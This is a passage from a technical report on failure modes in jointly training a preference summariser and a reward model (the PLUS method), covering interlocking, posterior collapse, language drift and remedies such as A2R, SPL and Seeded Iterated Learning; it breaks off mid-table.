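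**Freezing the summariser after one epoch** would leave the reward model to finish training alone on fixed summaries, which is ordinary supervised learning. This should be the safest of the three options, because the reward model would no longer have to adapt to changing summaries. However, the summariser could no longer add anything it had left out.

**Warm-starting the reward model** would mean first training it on summaries from the untrained summariser. This option has the best indirect support, since both rubric systems begin with a warm start and gain a lot from it. It would also avoid training the summariser against a reward model with a random output layer. But the rubric systems warm-start both models on worked examples of good rubrics and judgements, while PLUS has no examples of good summaries. The reward model may also make little use of summaries at first, since those from an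 untrained summariser barely improved its accuracy on UltraFeedback-P2.

Testing these remedies would take fairly little compute. The warm start needs one extra training run before the loop begins, and freezing the summariser makes the later epochs faster because there is no new text to generate.

### When one model learns much faster

Developers can also leave both models unfrozen and make one learn much faster than the other. The mathematical theory behind this is called two-time-scale stochastic approximation. The fast model should always have time to adapt to the slow one, so the slow model effectively trains with an up-to-date version of the fast one.

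Suppose that the reward model, with weights φ, is the fast one and the summariser, with weights θ, is the slow one. If the reward model always finds the best weights for the current summaries, the shared loss L(θ, φ) depends only on the summariser:

L*(θ) = the lowest value of L(θ, φ) over all φ

The summariser then has a single, fixed objective, L*. Its gradient can be calculated as if the reward model were fixed, because at the best φ a small change in φ has no first-order effect on the loss. Lowering L* means writing summaries that carry more information about the user's choices.

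The standard theorem guarantees that the fast model's distance from its best setting shrinks to zero and that the slow model behaves as if it were descending L*. The main assumptions are these:

- Both learning rates shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that neither model gets stuck early. The slow model's rate shrinks faster, so the ratio between the two grows without limit.
- For any fixed version of the slow model, the fast one has a single best setting, which it would reach from any starting point. This setting changes smoothly as the slow model changes.
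- The random errors in the gradients average out to zero and have limited variance, and the weights of both models stay within bounds.

Even then, the slow model may stop at a local optimum. The theorem rules out endless chasing but doesn't promise good summaries.

To see why the ratio matters, suppose the best setting for the reward model is a single number that moves by 0.01 with each summariser update. If the reward model closes 20% of the gap at each step, it ends up lagging by 0.04, or four summariser updates. If it closes only 2%, it lags by 0.49, or 49 updates. With fixed learning rates, the lag settles at a constant level above zero.

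PLUS meets these conditions only in part. Its reward model has the higher learning rate, as the theorem requires, but the rate is fixed at 18 times the summariser's, and the theorem needs the ratio to keep growing. Training is also short, while the guarantee applies in the long run. Neural networks usually have many equally good settings rather than one. The critic's outdated predictions can also bias the summariser's gradient.

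The reader may have no finite best setting. In the toy model from the previous section, for any message strength a above zero, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the reader's multiplier b grows. In that limit, training no longer pushes the writer to make the message clearer, however weak it is. Real preferences are noisy, which normally keeps the best scores finite. But a reward model that learns too fast from a small dataset can still become overconfident and leave the summariser with very little training signal.

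If the summariser were updated faster than the reward model, it would adapt fully to each version of that model, including the mistakes in early versions. This is a reason to update the reward model faster, although some research on related systems recommends slower updates for the model that reads the texts, so that it doesn't fit too closely to poor early ones.

A developer can also change how fast each model learns by changing the number of updates instead of the learning rate. In PLUS, the reward model could take several steps for each step the summariser takes. The extra steps would need little computation, because the summaries already exist, but repeating them on one batch would encourage overfitting. Using the same summaries with other preference pairs from the same users would reduce that risk. A useful experiment would compare one, four and sixteen reward model steps per round over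 several training runs, and measure the average accuracy and how much it varies.

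## How can the pair settle on uninformative or second-best summaries?

Even with a well-chosen schedule, the two models can reach a state that neither can improve alone. One such state is interlocking, where each model has adapted to the other's poor choice. Another is collapse, where the reward model ignores the summary, so training does not reward the summariser for including anything useful. Researchers have found both problems in simpler systems than PLUS. Nam and colleagues report neither, so the concern that they could occur in PLUS is based on analogy with those systems.

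### Interlocking

The term comes from work on rationale models, which are classifiers designed to show which part of a text they relied on. One network, the generator, picks part of the input, such as a sentence from a beer review. Another, the predictor, sees only that part and predicts whether the review is positive. The generator is the writer here and the predictor is the reader, although the generator selects words instead of composing them. Both learn from the predictor's loss.

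In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), Mo Yu and colleagues explain the trap with a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. They give an example of the loss for each combination of choices:

| | Predictor fitted to the better sentence | Predictor fitted to the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Generator picks the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
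| Generator picks the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

Suppose both models start with the worse sentence, which gives a loss of 2. If only the generator switches, the predictor receives a sentence it hasn't learned to use, and the loss rises to 10. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. The loss falls to 1 only if both switch together, but each model is trained as if the other will not change.

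Changing the generator gradually doesn't help either. If it picks the better sentence with probability p, the average loss is 2 + 8p with a predictor fitted to the worse sentence and 20 − 19p with one fitted to the better sentence. These losses are equal at p = 2/3. Below that, the predictor fitted to the worse sentence is best, and it pushes the generator back towards p = 0.

### Why the loss has more than one resting place

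Mo Yu and colleagues prove that this shape is general. Let p(z) be the probability that the writer produces text z, and let ℓ(z, φ) be the average loss when a reader with weights φ receives that text. For a fixed reader, the overall loss is a weighted average:

L(p, φ) = Σ p(z) · ℓ(z, φ)

This is linear in the writer's probabilities. Now let L*(p) be the loss with the best possible reader for p. Take two writers, p₁ and p₂, and a mixture that behaves like p₁ a share w of the time and like p₂ otherwise. If φ_m is the best reader for the mixture, then

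L*(mixture) = w·L(p₁, φ_m) + (1 − w)·L(p₂, φ_m) ≥ w·L*(p₁) + (1 − w)·L*(p₂)

The equality follows from linearity. The inequality holds because a reader chosen for the mixture can't do better with p₁ than the reader chosen for p₁, and the same goes for p₂. L* therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, which means it is concave.

Unless it is flat, a concave loss curve has its low points only at the ends, where the writer always produces the same text. The slope moving away from an end equals the current reader's loss with the alternative text minus its loss with the current one. If the current reader does worse with the alternative, the writer stays at that end, even when a retrained reader would do better with the alternative.

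### From selected sentences to written summaries

The proof also holds when the writer generates its own text instead of selecting sentences. A summariser has far more possible texts and a separate set of probabilities for each user's history, but with the reward model fixed, the average loss is still linear in those probabilities. L* is therefore concave in them for PLUS too. It isn't concave in the summariser's weights, but the weights affect the loss only through the probabilities, so a state that is stable in the probabilities is also stable in the weights.

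This can happen even when the reader is strong. In the toy model, an ideal reader can bring the loss to 0 if the writer always uses the same one of the two codes, but the loss is 0.693 if the writer uses each code half the time.

A second-best state is more worrying because its loss really is higher. Suppose a group of users cares about honesty, but the summariser has settled on saying they like cautious wording. Honest answers are often cautious, so the best reward model for this summary predicts 65% of the users' choices, with an average loss of 0.647. The summary "cares most about honesty" would allow 75% accuracy and a loss of 0.562. But if the reward model ignores this unfamiliar summary and gives each response a 50% chance, its loss is 0.693, so the summariser gets a higher reward by sticking to "cautious wording".

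Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it tends to push the writer towards the extremes, as in the example of Rubric-ARM's two rubrics. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward narrows a model's outputs even without a second learner. Once a summariser stops writing an alternative, the reward model gets no examples from which to learn what that alternative means.

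### What weakens the trap

Pretraining probably helps most. In the honesty example, the reward model can use the better summary imperfectly and still get a lower loss. If it gives the more honest response a probability of 60%, its loss with that summary is 0.612, which is below 0.647. The break-even point is about 55%, and a language model that has learned roughly what "honesty" means may well start above that.

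The Pets experiments support this, since reward models trained only on cat and dog lovers could also use PLUS summaries of rabbit and bird lovers. The networks that Mo Yu and colleagues studied started with only pretrained vectors for individual words and learned everything else from about 60,000 to 70,000 beer reviews or 1,600 film reviews. Still, "rabbits" is an easy word to apply. A pretrained reward model may start below the break-even point when the distinction is finer, such as between "honest" and "truthful".

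The KL penalty also works against the trap because its convexity can offset some of the loss's concavity. Suppose the original summariser wrote "cautious wording" and "honesty" equally often, and the reward model ignores the second. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the summariser would settle at writing "honesty" 39% of the time. With 0.01, the value PLUS uses on UltraFeedback, it would do so about 1% of the time, and with 0.001 practically never. If a summary still appears occasionally, the reward model could still learn to use it. PLUS's short runs may also end long before the summariser settles at these rates.

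A very large penalty removes the trap but also most of the benefit of training. In the two-sentence example, with a KL coefficient of 30 and a reference writer that picks each sentence half the time, only one stable state remains, in which the writer picks the better sentence 43% of the time. The prediction loss there is about 5.5, higher than at either end.

### A second predictor

Mo Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy called A2R (attention-to-rationale). Its generator gives every sentence a weight. A "hard" predictor receives only the sentences with the largest weights, while a "soft" predictor receives the whole text, with each sentence's internal representation scaled by its weight. The generator and the soft predictor learn from the soft predictor's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. The hard predictor learns from its own loss plus the same penalty. The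 soft predictor is used only during training.

The soft predictor helps because it receives some information from every sentence with a positive weight, so it can learn to interpret the better sentence while the generator still favours the worse one. Under certain assumptions, its loss is convex in the weights, so it has no second-best local minimum. On its own, though, the soft predictor would be a poor guide to which sentences matter. It does best when it can use several at once, so the weights may spread out or even favour the less informative sentence. The disagreement penalty pulls them back towards a selection that also works for the hard predictor.

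To test A2R, the researchers created interlocking in two experiments. The task was to predict a beer's rating for aroma or palate (how it feels in the mouth), but the first sentence of a review usually describes the beer's appearance. In one experiment, they trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs before joint training. In the other, they added to the first sentence a punctuation mark that matched the rating up to 80% of the time. The table compares A2R with the standard method of training a generator and a predictor. "Overlap" is the F1 score between the selected words and those people had marked as relevant, on a scale from 0 to 100.

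| Task and obstacle | Standard: accuracy | Standard: overlap | A2R: accuracy | A2R: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 epochs on first sentences | 82.6 | 61.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 |
| Aroma, 15 epochs | 80.4 | 49.3 | 81.8 | 51.7 |
| Aroma, 20 epochs | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 epochs | 77.3 | 5.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 |
| Palate, 15 epochs | 77.1 | 1.3 | 80.9 | 27.7 |
| Palate, 20 epochs | 75.6 | 0.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 |
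| Aroma, 80% punctuation clue | 83.3 | 3.4 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| Palate, 80% punctuation clue | 82.0 | 0.6 | 83.6 | 43.5 |

A2R escaped, often only partly, in every case except palate with 20 epochs, where it chose the first sentence 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the disagreement penalty, so that the generator learned from the soft predictor alone, it still chose the first sentence 97.3% of the time. They suspect that the predictor had become so confident that its gradients were close to zero, which would leave the generator with almost no gradient to learn from, even with a convex loss.

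In these experiments, accuracy is a poor indicator of whether the method has chosen the right sentences. With the 80% punctuation clue, the standard method chose the first sentence for aroma 99.9% of the time, yet predicted 83.3% of ratings correctly. With a 70% clue, it mostly chose the right sentences and predicted 84.7% correctly.

Without artificial obstacles, the gains were smaller. A2R's overlap was 70.0 for aroma and 58.0 for palate, compared with 65.9 and 51.0 for the standard method. For appearance, which the first sentence usually describes, the two methods scored about the same. On film reviews, A2R scored 34.9 and the standard method 24.1, but an earlier system built on BERT, a pretrained language model, had reached 32.2. This is consistent with pretraining reducing the problem, though the BERT system also differed in other ways.

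A2R doesn't transfer directly to a summariser. A review has a short, fixed list of sentences, so a network can blend them by giving each a weight. Possible summaries don't form such a list, and a blend of "likes cautious wording" and "cares about honesty" isn't text a language model can read. Blending token by token doesn't solve this, because each token in a summary depends on the ones before it.

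A developer could achieve the same purpose in a different way, by continuing to train the reward model on alternative summaries. For example, the summariser could write several summaries of each user, and the reward model could train on all of them, along with a few from the frozen original summariser. The reward model would then learn to use descriptions that the current summariser rarely writes. This is easy to try, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

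### Collapse

Interlocked models still communicate, if badly. Collapsed models don't, as at the toy model's dead point.

The most thoroughly studied case is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learns to compress data. The encoder turns an input, such as a restaurant review, into a probability distribution over vectors. The decoder tries to reproduce the input from a vector drawn from that distribution. The training loss has two parts:

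loss = reconstruction error + KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior

The prior is the same for every input, so any information the encoder puts into the vector increases the KL penalty. A powerful decoder can often predict the next word of a review from the previous words, without the vector. If it does so, the encoder minimises its loss by outputting the prior for every review. The vector is then pure noise, and the decoder gains nothing by using it. This state is called posterior collapse, and neither network can reduce the loss by changing on its own.

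He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, traced how training reaches this state. They used artificial data and a vector with a single number so they could plot both networks' behaviour. At the start, neither network linked the vector to the input. The decoder then began to associate different inputs with different values, but the encoder lagged behind and kept sending nearly the same distribution for all of them. Because the values the decoder received didn't match the associations it was learning, it gradually came to ignore the vector.

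To let the encoder catch up, they trained it before each decoder update until its loss stopped improving, which usually took 30 to 100 updates. They returned to ordinary training once the vectors stopped gaining information about the inputs, usually within five epochs. On questions and answers from Yahoo, the ordinary VAE collapsed completely, using none of its 32 vector components. With the extra encoder updates, it used eight, and the vector carried about 3 nats (4.3 bits) of information.

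The method improved the model only modestly. The average loss per text fell from 329.0 to 328.2, while a plain language model with no vector had 328.0. On Yelp reviews the method had a lower loss than the plain language model, 356.9 compared with 358.1. Training took 2.2 times as long as for an ordinary VAE on Yahoo and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. Limiting the encoder to 10 updates saved time but brought back much of the problem, with only 1 nat of information on Yelp compared with 2.6 for the full method. A year later, *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) criticised the added training time and proposed normalising the encoder's outputs across each batch instead, which prevents them from becoming identical.

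PLUS has a KL penalty, as a VAE does, but it doesn't favour uninformative messages in the same way. It keeps the summariser close to what the original model would write from the same user's history, and that model already writes different summaries for different users. If the reward model stopped using the summaries, the penalty would pull the summariser back to its original, rather generic descriptions. The pair could recover if the reward model then learned to use information in those descriptions. In a VAE, the penalty removes the information that the decoder could have learned to use.

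### Collapse in models of user preferences

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the vector method that Nam and colleagues compared with PLUS, applies the VAE design to preferences. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the encoder reads several of a user's past choices and outputs a distribution over vectors. The reward model uses a vector from that distribution to score responses. Training minimises the usual preference loss plus a KL penalty for moving the distribution away from a fixed prior. Both networks learn by ordinary gradient descent, because a vector, unlike a text, can change smoothly.

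Poddar and colleagues reported predictions 10–25% better than those of existing methods on language data, with vectors that separated users by type. Two years later, in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL often collapses on harder data. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the share of vector components that vary from user to user, both averaged over three runs. SPL is Kim and Kim's own method.

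| Data and model | Shared reward model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback-P2, Llama 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 (88%) | 63.3 (93%) |
| UltraFeedback-P2, Llama 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 (91%) | 63.7 (97%) |
| UltraFeedback-P4, Llama 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 (0%) | 61.6 (82%) |
| UltraFeedback-P4, Llama 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 (0%) | 62.2 (96%) |

On P4, VPL collapsed completely with both models, and it did so again when the KL weight was ten times higher or lower. On P2, the vectors varied widely between users, but VPL was no more accurate than a reward model given no information about the user. This shows that a message can vary without being useful. Similarly, Nam and colleagues' own result for VPL on P2 was barely above that of a shared model.

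The KL weights in these experiments were tiny, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the penalty is very unlikely to have outweighed a useful signal. Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to the reward model also receiving the full prompt and both responses, which are enough to predict many choices without the vector, while the vector is noisy early in training. In collapsed runs, the encoder's output carried some information at first and then drifted to the prior. Once the reward model ignores the vector, even a very weak penalty is enough to cause this drift.

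The same reasoning suggests that PLUS's reward model is most likely to ignore the summary when knowing about the user adds little accuracy. The risk is therefore probably greater on PRISM, where even the users' own survey answers add little, than on P2, where a true description of the user raises accuracy a lot and the reward model has much to gain from a good summary.

SPL starts from the observation that swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a user's history creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. In a VPL run that worked, the swap reversed the sign of the encoder's average vector, while in a collapsed run it changed almost nothing. SPL makes three changes:

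- An extra loss term rewards the encoder for producing opposite vectors for opposite users.
- Further layers turn the encoder's bell curve into a more flexible distribution, and treat the information that reverses under a swap separately from the information that doesn't.
- The reward model uses the vector to rescale and shift its representation of the text, so that a clear vector can have more influence than an uncertain one.

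SPL never collapsed in the tests and took under 2% more computing time than VPL. On P4 with the 8B model, the extra loss term alone left every component inactive, and the new layers alone raised accuracy to 59.1%. Adding either of the other two changes to the layers raised it to about 62%. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the full method was still 61.4% accurate with the 3B model. Without the third change, accuracy fell to 58.1%, although 80% of the components remained active.

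Part of this idea could carry over to text. A developer could add an imaginary opposite for each user in the batch, with both the old choices and the new one reversed. A reward model that didn't use the summaries could then do no better than a loss of 0.693, so training would push it strongly to use them. But many of the imaginary users would prefer responses that nobody wants, such as unhelpful ones, and the reward model would lose what it had learned about quality in general. Keeping the share of opposites small might be a reasonable compromise.

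*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports "posterior collapse" in VPL on two simulated control tasks, but there the encoder's outputs stopped being valid numbers. That numerical failure is a different problem from a reward model learning to ignore the summary.

### Which model should lead?

Published advice conflicts on which model to favour in training. He and colleagues give the writer extra updates. *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) also favours the writer, giving the predictor in a rationale model a lower learning rate than the generator so that the predictor doesn't overfit to poor early selections. Rubric-ARM, by contrast, trains its judge before its rubric generator in every round, and PLUS gives its reward model a much higher learning rate than its summariser.

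Both sides can be right, because a reader can fail in two ways. An untrained reader gives the writer mostly noise, and training the reader more fixes this. A reader that has overfitted to poor texts gives the writer a clear but misleading signal, which gets worse with more training on the same texts. This can happen quickly. In the beer experiments, the standard method's overlap for aroma fell from 61.5 to 11.0 when the predictor's pretraining on first sentences increased from 10 to 20 epochs.

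The quality of the texts that the reader learns from matters at least as much as which model is trained first. Rubric-ARM's judge is first trained on rubrics from a generator that has already imitated good examples, while the predictor in the beer experiments was first trained on sentences that were almost always irrelevant. Nam and colleagues' suggested warm start for PLUS, on summaries from an untrained summariser, lies somewhere between the two. If those summaries are only incomplete, the reward model should still learn to use them. If they are mostly about the wrong things, it may learn to ignore them or to rely on accidental clues.

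Extra updates are also less practical for a summariser than for a VAE's encoder. The encoder receives an exact gradient through the vector, so it can take 50 extra updates and learn from each one. The summariser has only a noisy estimate of its gradient, and one pass through UltraFeedback-P2 gives PLUS about 39 rounds. If the summariser used 30 to 100 rounds for each reward model update, the reward model would hardly learn.

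A sensible compromise would be to warm-start the reward model on informative and varied summaries, then lower its learning rate once the loop begins so that the summariser can keep up. For artificial users, some of those summaries could be the true descriptions that Nam and colleagues gave to their oracle. These descriptions could also be used to test directly for interlocking on P4, where PLUS reaches only about 62%. One set of runs would start with a reward model trained on summaries from an untrained summariser, and another with one trained on the true descriptions. If the second set finished clearly higher, the first had probably stopped in a second-best state. If both finished near 62%, short histories would be a more likely explanation.

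## Do the summaries keep their ordinary meaning?

Even when joint training avoids interlocking and collapse, the summaries can still mislead people. The shared loss doesn't measure whether a summary is true, or whether a person reading it would make the same predictions as the reward model. In experiments with older, smaller models, joint training turned ordinary English into something close to a private code. PLUS seems to have avoided the extreme form of this problem, but the paper reports no test of whether the summaries are accurate.

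### Why the loss allows a private code

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, break a very similar loss into parts that show why the wording is free to change. (They are not the team behind RACE.) POPI is a method for personalising chatbots. Its summariser works much like the one in PLUS, but its reader is a generator, the model that writes the responses. The generator's own probabilities serve as scores, so a response scores highly if the summary makes the generator more likely to write it. The average loss is then

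loss = reader's error + C − information in the summary

C is the uncertainty about the user's choice before anyone reads the summary, and it doesn't depend on either model. The information term measures how much the summary reduces that uncertainty. The reader's error is the gap between the reader's predictions and the best possible predictions from the summary.

The information term doesn't change if the summariser consistently swaps "cats" and "dogs". Only the reader's error depends on the wording. Suppose a frozen reader gives a 90% probability to the response about the animal named in the summary, and users always choose the response about their favourite animal. The loss is 0.105 with the ordinary words and 2.303 with the swapped ones, so training strongly favours the ordinary words. A reader that can learn the swap will bring the loss close to zero in both cases, as in the toy model's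 reversible code.

A complete swap of meanings is unlikely when both models start out knowing English, but smaller changes are more plausible. The phrase "balanced answers" might come to mean a preference for long responses because the two happened to occur together in early batches. A word limit also favours dense notation over full sentences.

### Three kinds of drift

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, list three kinds of language drift, following a paper by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues from the same year. They call the third kind functional drift and give the example of an agent that agrees to one trade and then makes another. For a summary, "pragmatic drift" is a clearer name, because the problem is how the reader uses the text. Here is an invented summary for each kind, all written about a user who likes short answers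 backed by evidence:

| Kind of drift | Summary | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | "short short evidence user no story" | The content is right, but the text is no longer normal English |
| Semantic | "The user enjoys long personal stories." | The text is fluent but false, and the reward model has learned to read it as the opposite |
| Pragmatic | "The user values well-supported answers." | The text is fluent and true, but the reward model has learned to favour any response that contains numbers |

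Anyone who reads the summary can notice structural drift, and the user can also notice semantic drift. Pragmatic drift isn't visible in the text, so even the user would approve the summary.

### Early experiments with translation

Drift occurs when agents start with a human language and lose it. The first evidence of it came from research on emergent communication, which studies agents that learn to communicate by solving tasks together. In the field's best-known game, described by Brandizzi (2023) in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a writer sees a picture and sends a message, and a reader uses the message to find that picture among several others. In many of these studies, the agents invent a language from nothing instead of starting with a human one.

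In 2019, Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela designed a translation game to measure this. One model translates a French picture caption into English, and another translates the English into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the English can change during training. The pictures also have English captions written by people, so the researchers could track how much the English changed. They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

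According to the figures that Lu and colleagues reproduce, reinforcement learning raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. In one drifted phrase, "an old teaching" meant "an old man". Lee and his co-authors then added rewards for fluent English and for English that matched the picture. The English score recovered to 24.8 and the German score rose further, to 28.1, so drift wasn't necessary for doing the task well.

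### Seeded Iterated Learning

Those extra rewards need a language model and a set of pictures. Lu and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither, and borrowed an idea from the study of how human languages evolve. When each generation learns a language from a limited number of examples, regular patterns survive better than odd ones. Their method, Seeded Iterated Learning (SIL), starts with a writer and a reader that have already learned from human translations. They are the first "students", and each generation then goes as follows:

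1. Copy the students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train both teachers on the task. In the translation game, this takes 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher writer translate a set of captions, and train the student writer to imitate the results for 200 steps.
4. Freeze the student writer and train the student reader on its messages for 300 steps.
5. Start the next generation from the updated students.

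Each student continues from the previous generation's student. Lu and colleagues also tried resetting the students to the original pretrained model each generation, but the task score soon stopped improving. The students keep the human language because they start each generation with it and have only a few training steps in which to change.

The table compares SIL with other ways of training the same models, with results averaged over five runs. The last column shows how often a separate model could use the English text to pick the right picture out of 20.

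| Method | German score | English score | Right picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Writer frozen, reader trained | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Both trained | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| Both trained, with a limit on English length | 26.9 | 23.4 | 18.9 |
| Both trained, with human translations mixed in | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7 |
| The same, with five times the weight on human translations | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5 |
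| SIL | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7 |

SIL produced the best German score and left the English score unchanged. Freezing the writer also preserved the English score, but achieved only half of SIL's gain in German. Mixing in human translations worked nearly as well as SIL at the lower weight, but the German score was almost four points lower at the higher weight. PLUS can't use that method because it has no human-written summaries to mix in, whereas SIL needs only the pretrained model.

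The overhead is modest. The imitation and reader phases add 500 steps to every 4,000, or about 12%, and the system has to store a second pair of models. The phase lengths also need tuning. In a simpler game with an artificial language, a short teacher phase did badly because imitation kept interrupting the task training, and a long one because the teachers had drifted before the students copied them.

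Two further results support the explanation that imitation filters out irregular language. After the imitation phase, a separate language model usually scored the student's English as more natural than its teacher's. When Lu and colleagues switched SIL off partway through training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

SIL could miss a consistent change of meaning in user summaries, because imitation filters out what is hard to learn and such a change is easy to learn. If the teacher wrote "dogs" for every cat lover, the student would copy that rule as readily as the correct one. The results fit this concern. SIL made the English more natural, but no more useful for identifying the picture than before training, and it still produced nonsense for rare words. When 22 people compared the English outputs, they clearly preferred SIL's to those of plain joint training,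 but there were too few comparisons to tell whether they preferred SIL's to the original model's. All these results come from networks that are tiny by current standards, so they show that drift can happen but give little indication of how fast it would happen in a modern language model.

### Can outside models use PLUS summaries?

If PLUS's summaries were written in a private code, they would be useless to a model that had never trained with them. Nam and colleagues tested this on PRISM by giving summaries to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In one experiment, each model picked which of two responses a person had preferred, with and without a summary of that person. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

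| Conversations | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with summary | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About values (277) | 65.7 | 77.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Controversial (307) | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| With new users (308) | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

GPT-4o improved in every row, most on controversial conversations. This is good evidence against a wholly private code, since GPT-4o can only have used the ordinary meaning of the words. The correct answers were real people's choices, so the result doesn't depend on labels from another model.

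This is weaker evidence that the summaries describe individuals well. GPT-4.1 scored 69.1% on controversial conversations without any information about the user, so much of GPT-4o's 21-point gain may have come from general advice that GPT-4.1 didn't need. A summary that asks for balanced, detailed answers would help GPT-4o predict most people's choices. GPT-4.1 gained about three points in two rows, which could be chance, and it gained nothing for new users.

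In the other experiment, the GPT models wrote responses to new prompts from the 308 people who weren't in the training data. The oracle reward model, which is given people's survey answers about what they value, judged the responses. Those written with a PLUS summary beat the default ones 72% to 28% for GPT-4o and 69% to 31% for GPT-4.1.

That judge predicts only 62.3% of new users' real choices. If it made random errors at that rate, the personalised responses could win at most 62.3% of the time, even if all of them were better. The 72% win rate means either that these pairs were easier to judge than PRISM's, or that the judge consistently favours some quality that the summaries ask for, such as detail. Nam and colleagues don't report what happens when GPT-4o receives a different user's summary or one from an untrained summariser, which would distinguish between these explanations.

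The published examples suggest that the summaries are readable but not always precise. One PRISM summary describes a balance between detail and brevity that would suit almost anyone. It also includes the claim that "the assistant prefers clear explanations", which should refer to the user. A summary from Pets correctly identifies a cat lover but adds that the user isn't interested in "human effects". That artificial user was defined only by a preference for cats over dogs, so nothing supports the addition.

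Even when no drift has taken place, ordinary English leaves room for an outside model to also apply a true summary in the wrong place. One summary included a statement that the user valued autonomy, which presumably referred to how the user likes an assistant to treat them. When this user asked why people like cats, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 linked the independence of cats to the user's own love of independence.

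### Keeping the reader frozen

Chen and colleagues avoided joint training in POPI so that other models could use the summaries. In the first stage, the summariser learns with GRPO while the generator stays frozen. In an optional second stage, the generator trains on the finished summaries. The main experiments used Llama models with 3 billion parameters for both roles.

They then gave the summaries to eight other generators, including Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o, which was given a true description of each user, compared the personalised responses with those the same generator wrote without any information about the user. The table shows how often the personalised responses won, averaged over the eight generators.

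| Task | Full history | Untrained summariser | POPI summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining science at the right level | 63.1 | 55.8 | 70.8 |
| Writing reviews in the right tone and length | 62.9 | 54.3 | 79.9 |
| Open-ended conversation | 43.0 | 47.6 | 52.6 |

The summaries clearly transferred on the first two tasks. On science explanations, they also beat those from an untrained model thirty times the size, whose summaries had a win rate of 64.0%. Training shortened the summaries from about 536 tokens to 53, but brevity doesn't explain the gains, because the untrained summariser's results didn't improve when Chen and colleagues asked it for equally brief summaries.

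Some individual results are worse than the averages suggest. With DeepSeek-R1, the trained summaries did worse than the full history on science explanations, 70.9% against 79.4%. On open-ended conversation, Claude 4 Sonnet won only 37.6% of the time with POPI's summaries, so they made its responses worse. Each of these figures is uncertain by about seven points. A summary tuned to one frozen reader therefore usually works well for another, but not always.

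Chen and colleagues also tested joint training by alternating the two stages over several rounds. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether a loop damages the text, but it used smaller models, with 1 billion parameters, and one training run for each method. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the summary shifted the generator towards the response the user preferred.

| | Summariser first, then generator | Alternating |
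|---|---|---|
| Average summary length (tokens) | 223 | 2,048 |
| Accuracy with the trained generator | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| Win rate with the trained generator | 58.1 | 54.6 |
| Accuracy with the original generator | 69.4 | 57.8 |
| Win rate with the original generator | 52.5 | 17.0 |

The alternating summariser did about as well as the other one when paired with its own partner, but its summaries were much worse than no summary when given to the original generator. Measuring only the pair's joint performance would not have revealed this problem.

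The loop certainly made the summaries less useful to others, but this doesn't show that they had become a private code. The words may have kept their meanings, and the summaries' length may explain much of the damage. They averaged almost exactly 2,048 tokens, which suggests that nearly all of them hit a length limit. Small generators perform poorly with long inputs. In the transfer tests, a generator with 1 billion parameters won only 18.8% of the time with summaries from the untrained summariser, which were in ordinary English and about a quarter as long.

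PLUS also trains both models, yet its summaries help GPT-4o. Its prompt includes an instruction to keep summaries short, which may be enough to prevent runaway length. The models also have less time to adapt to each other. One pass through 20,000 training examples takes about 78 rounds in PLUS, while the first stage of POPI makes 2,500 updates on the same number of examples. Longer PLUS runs might look more like POPI's alternating version.

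Other work also supports using a reader that doesn't learn. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter summariser against a fixed reader and reported gains of 0.76% to 8.70% when other models used its summaries. They first taught the summariser to imitate worked examples. To make these, they asked a language model to explain a user's later choices from the earlier ones, and kept only the explanations that let a model predict the user's actual choices. The same procedure could supply the examples of good summaries that PLUS lacks.

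### When predictions improve and the text gets worse

A frozen reader stops the pair from inventing a code, but the text can still become less faithful to what it describes. The best measurements of this come from rubrics, for which experts can write a reference version. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* describes ReVeR, the system whose rubric generator first imitates a teacher and then learns by reinforcement against a fixed judge. Its developers separately measured how often the judge picked the preferred response and how well the generated criteria matched those that experts had written for the same 542 prompts. They scored the match using F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

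| System | Accuracy, average of 11 tests | Match with experts, chat | Match with experts, exact instructions |
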